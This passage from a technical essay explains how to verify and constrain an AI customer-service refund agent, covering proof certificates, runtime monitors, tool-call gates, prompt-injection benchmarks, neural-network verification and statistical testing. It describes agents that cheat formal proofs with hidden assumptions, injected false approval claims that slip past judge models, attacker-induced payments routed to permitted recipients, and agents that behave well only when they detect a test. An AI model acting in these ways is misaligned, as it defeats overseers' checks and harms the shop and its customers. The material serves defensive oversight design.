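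Faulty specifications also affect the benchmarks. *Vero* includes an audit that corrects specifications using machine-checked evidence against them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reuses only 423 Lean tasks from three of the vericoding benchmark's collections, and excludes the other collections because of their specifications.

### Assumptions that do all the work

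A proof may also rest on something that nobody has proved. Dafny lets a programmer write `assume(false)`, after which the verifier accepts everything, because any statement follows from a false one. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for any missing proof, and a user can also assume a statement by adding it as an axiom. An axiom like "every loop ends" contradicts the rest of the system and makes every theorem provable, even though it looks harmless in a long file.

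Bursuc and colleagues' validation script checks for such tricks. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the verifier would ignore the specification in between, but no model did this. Their manual inspection found no cheating that the script had missed.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and an unfinished proof appears in that list. Files that the shop didn't write need this check as well as a text search, because an assumption can hide in an imported file. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other entry requires an explanation. Comparator also makes this check, accepting only axioms on an approved list. The Xena Project recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that as of November, nobody had done this systematically for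 OpenAI's October release.

The conditions on a script's input are also assumptions. If the specification requires n to be both positive and below 1, no input qualifies and every script passes. The shop can rule this out by finding one realistic input that meets all the conditions. It also needs to check that each input meets them when the script runs, because a script with a proof for n ≥ 1 may hang if the agent calls it with n = 0.

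### Which outputs can carry a certificate

Programs and mathematical proofs can carry certificates, and so can plans in a formal model. Such a model lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes. A plan for an exchange might be "receive the parcel, inspect the item, send the replacement". The checker starts from the initial state, confirms that each action's conditions hold, applies its changes and then tests whether the goal holds at the end. Checking takes one pass through the plan, while finding the plan may require searching a huge number of action sequences. The certificate applies only to the model, so a certified plan can still fail if the model is wrong about the world, for example if it records the item as received but the parcel is empty.

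We can't yet certify advice, judgements or most prose, because nobody has a formal specification for them. To certify the answer to "Is this complaint justified?", a shop would need a precise definition of a justified complaint that covers torn packaging, vague photographs and customers who remember the order differently. A second language model's assessment of the answer may be useful evidence, but no checker can confirm that the assessment is right.

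Parts of a text can still be certified. The shop can require that the amount in a reply equal the result of a certified script and that the order number exist, and insert both into a fixed sentence. A reply made from that sentence would satisfy rule 3. The proof would not cover whether the rest of the message is true or helps the customer.

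## Keeping the system's actions within fixed bounds

Certificates for scripts don't prevent the agent from requesting a refund it shouldn't make. The shop can block such requests with a *monitor*, a component that checks each action before it takes effect and can stop it. To guarantee this, the shop has to route every payment through the monitor, and somebody has to prove an invariant about the monitor's small state, but nobody has to prove anything about the language model.

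### The refund limit by induction

For rule 1, the monitor stores one number, s, the euros the shop has paid out today. When the agent requests a refund of a euros, with a > 0, the monitor permits it only if

s + a ≤ 1,000,

and then raises s by a. The invariant is that s equals today's total refunds and is at most 1,000. It is the payment loop's invariant with s = 1,000 − `left`, and the same induction proves it. Both s and the total start at zero, a blocked request changes neither, and a permitted one raises both by a, to at most 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about where the requests come from, so it holds even if the model follows instructions that a customer hid in a message.

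The condition a > 0 is necessary because without it, a request for −500 euros would lower s by 500 even if the bank ignored the request, and the monitor could later permit 500 euros too much.

A monitor also avoids the undecidable question of whether a script will ever overpay. It can let the Goldbach script from the first section run and refuse the 2,000-euro payment if the script ever requests it.

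The proof covers only payments that pass through the monitor, and real systems have failed because actions took effect through unmonitored channels.

### Two requests at once

Suppose s is 900, and two conversations each request 80 euros at the same moment. If the monitor handles them in parallel, this can happen:

1. The check for the first customer reads s = 900.
2. The check for the second customer also reads s = 900.
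3. Both checks compute 900 + 80 = 980, which is within the limit, so both refunds go out.
4. Both checks set s to 980.

The shop has now paid 1,060 euros, but the monitor has recorded only 980, so it would still permit another 20. The induction step failed because it depends on s not changing between the check and the update.

The shop can fix this by making the check and the update a single indivisible step. Many databases can do this with one command that adds 80 to s only if the result is at most 1,000, and reports whether it did so. The second request then fails because s is already 980.

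If the payment follows this step, s counts the euros the shop has committed to paying. The invariant becomes "total paid ≤ s ≤ 1,000", which holds even if the program stops between the two steps. If the bank rejects a payment, the shop may lower s, but only once it knows the money will not go out. All copies of the monitor must share the same s, since two copies with separate counts would allow 2,000 euros a day.

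### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They see only the current run and can't predict what the program will do later. Schneider showed that any rule they enforce must meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
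- If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider describes such monitors as state machines. For example, a monitor that prevents a program from sending messages after it reads a file needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no permitted step for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. The refund monitor works the same way, except that its state is a number.

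Several monitors used together enforce all their rules. The shop can therefore write separate monitors for rules 1 and 2 and prove each one correct by itself. If the monitor for rule 2 blocks a refund that the monitor for rule 1 has already counted, s ends up too high. The monitor for rule 1 may then block a later refund that the limit allows, but the error can't let refunds exceed the limit.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods. A *static check* accepts or rejects a program before it runs and always finishes, so it can enforce a rule exactly only if compliance is decidable. A *program rewriter* changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule, for instance by replacing every call to `refund` with a call to a checked version. No static check can accept exactly the scripts that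 obey Rule 1, but a monitor or a rewriter can enforce the rule on every script.

Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier result, showing that Schneider's class is only an upper bound because it includes some rules that no monitor can enforce. Monitors can enforce exactly those rules in Schneider's class that a rewriter can also enforce.

A monitor may fail because it can't observe the relevant facts or because it can't compute the answer. If it has access to the amount of each refund but not the price of the order, it can't enforce rule 2, whatever algorithm it uses. The rule "never refund order n if program n halts" is an example of the second problem. It is a safety property because each violation happens at a definite moment, when the payment goes out. But the monitor would have to solve the halting problem before it could let a payment through.

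### Confidentiality and deadlines

A monitor can't enforce the confidentiality of the shop's fraud bit. Suppose a script tells a customer that the refund will take five days. The message reveals the bit if the script would have written "two days" had the bit been different, but reveals nothing about it if the script would have sent the same message either way. A monitor can't distinguish these cases because they differ only in a run that didn't happen.

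As Schneider points out, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, the shop could forbid a script from sending anything after it reads the secret bit. The script's messages then can't leak the bit, because it sent them all before reading it. However, this rule also blocks a harmless script that reads the bit, flags the case for a colleague and then sends every customer the same reply.

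A monitor can't enforce Rule 3 either, but for a different reason. The rule is a liveness property, so a monitor never detects a violation. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but a monitor that can only block actions still can't enforce it. The agent violates the rule by doing nothing until the deadline passes, so there is no action to block.

To enforce a deadline, the shop needs a component that acts by itself. A timer outside the agent could send a fixed reply after 23 hours and pass the case to a person. The guarantee would then depend on the timer and the mail server, whatever the agent did.

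### Gates for tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run. Many tool calls can't be undone, so the gate has to decide before the agent's next actions are known.

Ray sets two requirements. The gate must never let a violation through, whatever the agent requests. It must also be *transparent*, which means that it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence of requests that obeys the policy. If the gate has correct answers to all the conditions in the policy, it can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties where it can work out, from the record so far, whether the next action would cause a violation. (The policy must also permit at least one sequence of actions.)

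The proof constructs the gate, which tracks the record and blocks exactly those actions that would break the policy. It also shows that no gate can do this for a policy that isn't a safety property. Such a policy forbids some infinite sequence of actions even though every finite beginning of it has a compliant continuation. If the agent requests these actions one by one, a transparent gate has to permit each of them, because the sequence may still turn out to be compliant. It therefore permits the whole forbidden sequence. Ray shows that random choices by the gate don't help.

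Ray's example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A monitor that can hold payments back could wait for the confirmation and then release the payment. A gate that must decide immediately can't enforce the policy, because a payment it lets through may never be confirmed. The shop could instead require the confirmation to come before the payment, and this requirement is a safety property.

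A gate may also replace an action with a safe one. This doesn't let it enforce any new policies, but it may be more useful than blocking the action. If only 40 euros of the day's limit remain, the gate could replace an 80-euro refund with a request to pay it tomorrow. Gates over learned controllers are also called *shields*. According to Ray, shields usually assume that the gate can test the system's state exactly and has a finite model of the environment.

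Blocking works well for refunds because a payment that doesn't happen never breaks rules 1 or 2. It doesn't always work for machines, because a moving vehicle keeps moving when a monitor blocks its next command. The monitor then needs a *fallback controller* that can take over and brake, and the monitor's invariant has to guarantee that the vehicle always has enough room to stop.

The policy itself can also contain mistakes, and one simple check is whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that this question is undecidable if policies can use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. It becomes decidable, using a polynomial amount of memory, if counters only increase and the policy compares them only with fixed numbers. Daily limits per customer fit this restriction. The analysis can ignore how far a counter has passed its limit, and tracking one customer is enough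 to determine whether the limit can ever apply.

### Conditions that need judgement

Some conditions have no exact test. Ray gives the example of a policy against emailing personal data to people not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but another model has to judge whether the text contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Ray set each judge's blocking threshold with a statistical procedure meant to keep the share of missed violations below a chosen target. At a target of 5%, the resulting thresholds blocked every instruction for all 23 judges. At 10%, the threshold for Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

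These targets also depend on future violations resembling the examples used to set the threshold. When Ray added a short false claim of administrator approval to the text, the rate of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The shop should therefore base its conditions on amounts, order numbers and accounts wherever it can, since a program can check those exactly.

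### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray proves that we can't, in general, estimate a gate's effect by replaying old logs and counting what it would have blocked, because the logs don't record how the agent reacts to a refusal.

Suppose two agents each make two requests per conversation, and the first is a violation 10% of the time. If the first request is allowed, the second is always harmless, so logs recorded without a gate look the same for both agents. If the gate refuses the first request, one agent makes a harmless request next, while the other tries something new that is a violation 10% of the time.

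If the gate can't tell violations from harmless requests and must let no violation through, it has to block every first request, which blocks 0.9 harmless requests per conversation on average. For the agent that tries something new, it also has to block the second request, which raises the average to 1.8. Nobody can determine from the old logs which average applies.

Ray also ran an agent based on a small model through 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with a strict gate. The strict gate blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and the agent still completed 24.3% of tasks, but 30 attacks succeeded, and the improvement over no gate was not statistically significant.

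In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes these new attacks as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does later. Finding out how well a gate will perform therefore requires testing the agent with the gate switched on.

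### Lists of scripts to admit

The shop may also want to decide whether to let a script run at all, for example because a script that hangs would keep a customer waiting. No algorithm can accept exactly the scripts that always finish, but Pérez-Acle shows that a gate doesn't need to be that exact.

He separates the programs a gate *must* admit, O, from those it *may* admit, P. The gate needs a list A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

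O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gate that always reaches a decision exists if and only if some decidable list A fits between O and P. If the gate may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable list is enough. The proof is that the programs a gate admits form such a list, and any algorithm for such a list can serve as the gate. If the gate must admit every permitted program, A has to equal P and the impossibility result applies again.

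Suppose the shop must admit every script that adds up the prices of the items in an order. It could admit scripts whose only loops go through these items once and which call no function except `price`. A program can check this from the script's text. Every such script finishes if `price` always returns, because an order has finitely many items. This rule excludes the script that divides by repeated subtraction, which doesn't matter if the shop never promised to run it. The eBPF verifier and proof-carrying code also exclude some good programs.

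A crude list can leave out many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three, four or five states in a simple model small enough to classify exactly. A list of the machines that contain no forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, he listed the machines that never publish anything, and the share of safe machines included fell from 35.3% to 10.9% over the same range. Better lists would include more, and the shop can extend its own whenever it finds a useful kind of script that it can check.

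Someone whose requirement includes "never" or "for every input eventually" can follow Pérez-Acle's earlier advice and reword it to describe something the program visibly does. Otherwise, they can accept an incomplete list of compliant programs or enforce the requirement while the program runs. For the refund agent, run-time enforcement suits rules 1 and 2, and a list suits the requirement that scripts finish.

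### Gates and task success

Two research groups tested gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and is scored on whether it leaves a database in the correct state. In the airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand, including one that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each, then repeated the test with 15 new runs per task. In 78% of the observed failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

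*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which a simple program then enforces. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't get a request approved by claiming the customer agreed to it. Each decision takes about three microseconds.

| Test | Agent's model | Runs per condition | Success without gate | Success with gate |
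|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, repeated, Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Airline, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 250 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 250 | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Retail, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 456 | 52.4% | 50.2% |

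Gates can raise success on the airline tasks because a forbidden change usually makes the final database wrong. After a refusal, the agent can still find a correct solution, but doesn't always. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

The retail tools already check many of the rules, which leaves less for a gate to do. Yu and colleagues found a small loss there, but it was not statistically significant. In Reddy and colleagues' eight-task retail test, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, mostly because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests.

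A hand-written gate can make the same mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which belonged to the correct solution. Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounts for almost all of the improvement. Their software also lets a call through if a gate crashes, which is reasonable in an experiment. But if a gate that protects the shop's money crashes, the software should refuse the payment.

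### Violations and completed actions

Yu and colleagues also measured how many of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy. They wrote separate reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so that the gate was not tested against its own rules. With Gemma, the share of changes that broke a reference rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

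This depends partly on how we read the policy. The agent often made several changes after the customer said yes once. If one yes covers all the changes the agent announced, the airline rate is 36.8% without the gate and 2.6% with it, and the retail rate is 13.6% without the gate and 5.3% with it.

The agent also made fewer changes in the airline tasks, down from 353 to 116. The gate refused 226 attempts, most often because the customer hadn't confirmed the change. In the retail tasks, the number of changes fell only slightly, from 611 to 582, so inactivity doesn't explain the lower violation rate there.

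With Llama, the airline agent went from 413 changes to 28, yet it succeeded in 117 of 250 runs. At most 28 of those runs can have included a change, so at least 89 succeeded without one. An agent can therefore often succeed at the airline tasks by making no changes. A shop whose customers mostly have valid claims would probably see a smaller benefit, or a loss.

Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke two clauses missing from the gate's rules, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The gate also blocked some permitted requests. For example, a rule against modifying basic-economy flights stopped cabin upgrades that left the flights unchanged.

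Many rules were unusable when the language model first wrote them. One required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the two tools for identifying customers. Yu and colleagues' compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for structural faults like this. In a separate test without the compiler's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A gate that blocks everything never permits a violation, so a test that counts only violations would not reveal such faults.

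### Payments that the rules permit

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, using their own policies. In the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without the gate and in none with it. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% when the gate was added, though with 48 runs this difference could be due to chance. On AgentDojo's other tasks, the drop was as large as 76 percentage points. The gate treats recipients the user didn't name as suspicious, and in many of these tasks the agent has to find the recipient in a document.

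The banking policy permits payments to people the customer has paid before. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent the money to one of these people. With Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 trials, and the payments totalled $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of this in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question.

The benchmark doesn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, and the gate enforced its rules correctly. A daily limit like rule 1 would have reduced the loss. To prevent it, the gate would need a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested such a rule.

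## Proving or estimating properties of the trained network

Monitors and certificates work without knowing the language model's weights. But some claims are about the network itself, such as "a slightly darker photo gets the same answer" or "at most one reply in a thousand is wrong". We have to compute with the weights to prove the first kind of claim. We can check the second kind by testing a random sample of cases and estimating the failure rate.

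### Exact solving

Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. Up to x = 0.5, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x. Above that, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, which proves the claim.

An exact solver searches through the on-off patterns of the ReLUs. Many solvers represent each ReLU whose state is uncertain by a variable that must be 0 or 1, then pass the resulting problem to a general optimisation program. Because the number of patterns can grow exponentially, exact solving is practical only for small networks.

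### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, which an earlier section introduced, is cheaper but less precise. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the ranges gives

0 − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0,

so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This is correct, but it doesn't prove that y is never negative. The value −0.5 would require x to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second, and intervals don't record that both contain the same x.

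Linear bounds do keep track of x. Between x = 0 and x = 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the straight line 0.5x, which joins its two end points. Therefore

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0,

and one pass through the network proves the claim.

For the upper limit, we need a line *below* the second ReLU. The line 0 gives only y ≤ x ≤ 1, while the line x − 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, which is exact. Any line below the ReLU gives a correct bound, so a program can try many slopes and keep the tightest bound.

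### Branch-and-bound

If the bounds are too loose, we can split the problem and bound each part separately. With plain intervals, splitting the example at x = 0.5 is enough:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second is 0, so y lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, the first lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1.

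Neither part allows a negative y, so the proof is complete. *Branch-and-bound* repeats this until it has a proof for every part, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

Splitting the input range doesn't always let us prove a true bound. On a piece that lies above 0.5 and has width w, interval bounds put y between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, so with enough pieces we can prove y ≤ 0.51, but never y ≤ 0.5. If we instead split on whether the second ReLU is on, and use linear bounds, we can prove y ≤ 0.5 on each part. For a ReLU network, a search that splits on neurons must end, because eventually every neuron is fixed as on or off and only linear problems remain. It may still take exponential time, since the problem is NP-complete.

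Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. A small colour photo has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would create 2^3,072 pieces, far too many to check, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead.

### What the verifiers achieve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such programs every year. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover thirteen tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. These are five of the thirty sets of tasks:

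| Set | Parameters | Property | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence classifier gives one answer throughout a region | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision warnings for aircraft obey given rules | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | No pixel change of up to 1/255 alters the answer | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 100 seconds |
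| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't alter the answer | 20 minutes on average |

The regular track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs.

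These counts don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a network in everyday use. The vision-transformer set, for instance, excludes images with easily found counterexamples and images that a basic method could verify. Its networks have only two or three layers and replace a standard component with one that is easier to analyse. They classify about 60% of images correctly.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. A task on the large network VGG16 may change only one pixel of a large image, which leaves most neurons fixed as on or off and makes the proof easier. Conversely, a tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that are not fixed, which makes the same property harder to prove.

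Most of the properties concern *robustness*, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Other tasks cover the stability of controllers or monotonicity, which means that an output never falls when a certain input rises. No task involves checking whether the network's answer to the original image is correct beyond matching a label.

Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, one network trained this way classified 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct for 66.0% of the images under all pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained against changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 checks on six such networks ended without an answer.

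The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it with an AI coding agent in two months. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a correct one, which protects the ranking more than it protects users. The organisers want tools to supply checkable proofs eventually. Until then, users have to trust the verifier, even though rounding errors, which a later section covers, can make its answers wrong.

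### Proofs about language models

A network with 138 million parameters is still small compared with a modern language model. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because standard verification programs keep all the matrices they need on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread these matrices across several processors, using techniques from the training of large models.

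Another obstacle is that nobody has a useful formal description of "a similar message". In the safeNLP tasks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these lists into two classes, for example to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. A proof wouldn't cover a new paraphrase whose list falls outside the box, or the language model that produced the lists.

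Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a proof about a language model itself in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They allow every number to shift by a tiny amount and ask whether an attention head, one of the units that weigh tokens against each other, still gives most weight to the same token.

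For 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, one head in the first layer kept its target under every shift of up to 0.0005 in all 60 cases. Another head, which earlier researchers had given the same label, kept it in only one. These first-layer results are analytic proofs. Zhang and colleagues also bound the output of the whole model, but their bound includes an error term that they estimate from samples and then double. They report no counterexamples, but a sample can miss the worst case, so this falls short of a full proof. (They also give an analytic bound, which is looser.)

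The region covers shifts of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so it contains no text except the original.

Two other projects are also careful to limit their claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a small symbolic program, and verifies that this mechanism, which handles quotation marks, behaves as specified on 1,280 fixed prompts. It states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies replacements for parts of a transformer and combines their errors using a theorem in Lean. However, the errors are measured on recorded inputs, and the paper makes no formal claim about all inputs of a real model.

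### Understanding as a way to shorten proofs

Part of this work goes back to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024), which set out to prove a lower bound on how often a small transformer correctly picks the largest of K numbers. We could run the model on every input, but with 64 different numbers and K = 4 there are already 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. If we know how the model finds the largest number, we can check that mechanism instead and skip most of the runs.

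Gross and colleagues built several proofs that relied to different degrees on understanding how the model works. More understanding made the proofs shorter, and better explanations of the model gave tighter bounds for the same effort. The method can therefore also be used to test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it this way, as does follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

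The transformers were attention-only and had one layer. The main obstacle to larger models is that an explanation never fits the weights perfectly. The differences look like noise and would mostly cancel out in practice, but a worst-case proof has to assume they add up in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for typical-case estimates, which would not be guarantees.

### Bounds for a single prompt

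For much larger models, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives rigorous bounds on the probability that a reply to one fixed prompt passes a fixed check, such as "contains no leaked email address". It relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The program builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that, so far, the complete replies that pass the check have a total probability of 0.85, and those that fail have 0.05. The remaining 0.10 belongs to unfinished replies, which could pass or fail, so the chance of passing is between 0.85 and 0.95. The program can stop at any time and still give a correct range.

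Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt safe if the model's reply had at least a 90% chance of passing the check, and risky otherwise. A safe prompt could therefore still produce a failing reply up to one time in ten. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they proved that Llama 3.3 70B was risky on 279 and safe on one, and left 20 undecided. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes.

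The replies had at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so the method can't yet cover the refund agent's replies of up to 4,096 tokens. The figures also hold only when tokens are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, and only for the check as written. If the check is a toxicity classifier, for example, the proof doesn't account for insults the classifier misses.

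The same method shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough. Wadhwa and colleagues had two models write out their reasoning before completing code. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Three divided by the number of trials

A shop that rents its model usually lacks the access that these proofs need, but it can still run tests. Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of all requests. The chance that it handles n independent, randomly chosen requests without a single failure is

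(1 − p)^n.

We look for the largest p at which a clean result still has a 5% chance. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean trials.

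The 95% describes the method, not this particular agent. An agent that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. But if the shop tests twenty agents that each fail exactly 0.1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. Quoting the 95% for an agent picked for its clean record would be misleading, so the shop should test its choice again on new requests.

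The same applies after repairs. If an agent failed on three complaints and now handles them correctly, the shop can't count this as a test without failures, because it adjusted the agent to those complaints. And 3,000 requests made by rewording 30 old ones may provide little more information than 30 trials, which would put the bound near 10%.

If some trials fail, the *Clopper–Pearson* method gives the corresponding range. For example, one failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. Wadhwa and colleagues use this method to extend their results from single prompts to a large set of requests combined with hostile instructions. They drew 300 prompts at random from the set and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the set makes each of the five models reveal a leaked address with a probability above 10%. Other researchers have issued similar certificates for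 bias, multi-turn conversations and an agent's choice of tools.

### Conformal calibration

Sampling can also help to set a threshold. Suppose a second model gives each proposed message a score for how likely it is to reveal personal data, and the shop blocks high scores. *Conformal calibration* chooses the threshold from examples of known violations:

1. Collect m violations and have the judge score them.
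2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block everything at or above it.

If a new violation is *exchangeable* with the m examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest k places, so the chance of missing it is at most k/(m + 1), however inaccurate the judge is. With 99 examples and k = 5, the bound is 5%.

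A bad judge makes the threshold useless. If it gives some violations the same score as ordinary messages, the threshold may have to be so low that the shop blocks almost everything. Ray notes that the guarantee may hold only because the gate blocks every action. With fewer than 19 examples, no choice of k meets a 5% target, so the shop can meet it only by blocking everything.

The 5% is an average over all violations, so the gate could miss every violation written in Dutch if these make up 5% of the total. The 5% bound is also per violation, so the bound on missing at least one of ten violations rises to 50%.

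Some neural-network verifiers use the same idea for large networks. Two VNN-COMP entries include a conformal mode, whose results hold only with a stated probability.

### When the figures no longer apply

All these estimates assume that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. A failure rate measured in October may be wrong once the shop starts selling furniture or Christmas returns arrive, because the requests will have changed.

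An attacker causes a bigger problem. Suppose one message in a million makes the agent reveal a customer's address. The shop will almost certainly miss it in 3,000 trials, and it would hardly matter among ordinary customers. But someone who discovers the message can send it every day, and the agent will fail every time. Conformal thresholds have the same weakness, because an attacker chooses messages that score low, so those messages are not exchangeable with the examples.

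The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose one agent always follows the rules and another follows them only if a request looks like a test. Both will pass every test that the second agent recognises. Santos-Grueiro (2026) generalises this in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, arguing that a finite number of behavioural tests can reveal violations but can't establish which of several underlying dispositions an agent has if its behaviour may depend on signs of evaluation. The argument doesn't show that any particular model behaves differently when tested, only that a clean record can't rule it out.

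The shop can partly avoid this problem by checking real conversations after they have ended. If it picks 3,000 of last month's conversations at random, the agent couldn't have known which ones to handle well. If the reviewers find no mistakes, the 0.1% bound holds for last month, provided that they would have noticed every mistake. The bound doesn't cover an agent that waits for a particular date or an unusually large order before making mistakes.

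A proof from the weights covers every input in its region, however rare the input is, whoever chose it, and whether or not the network can recognise a test. But the regions that verifiers can handle are tiny compared with everything a customer might write. Sampling can cover the whole range of ordinary requests and measure properties that only a person can judge, but it gives little information about rare cases. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials. Agarwal's point that finitely many queries can't certify all inputs isn't an objection to estimates from sampling, which aren't meant to certify them all.

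### What the shop could use

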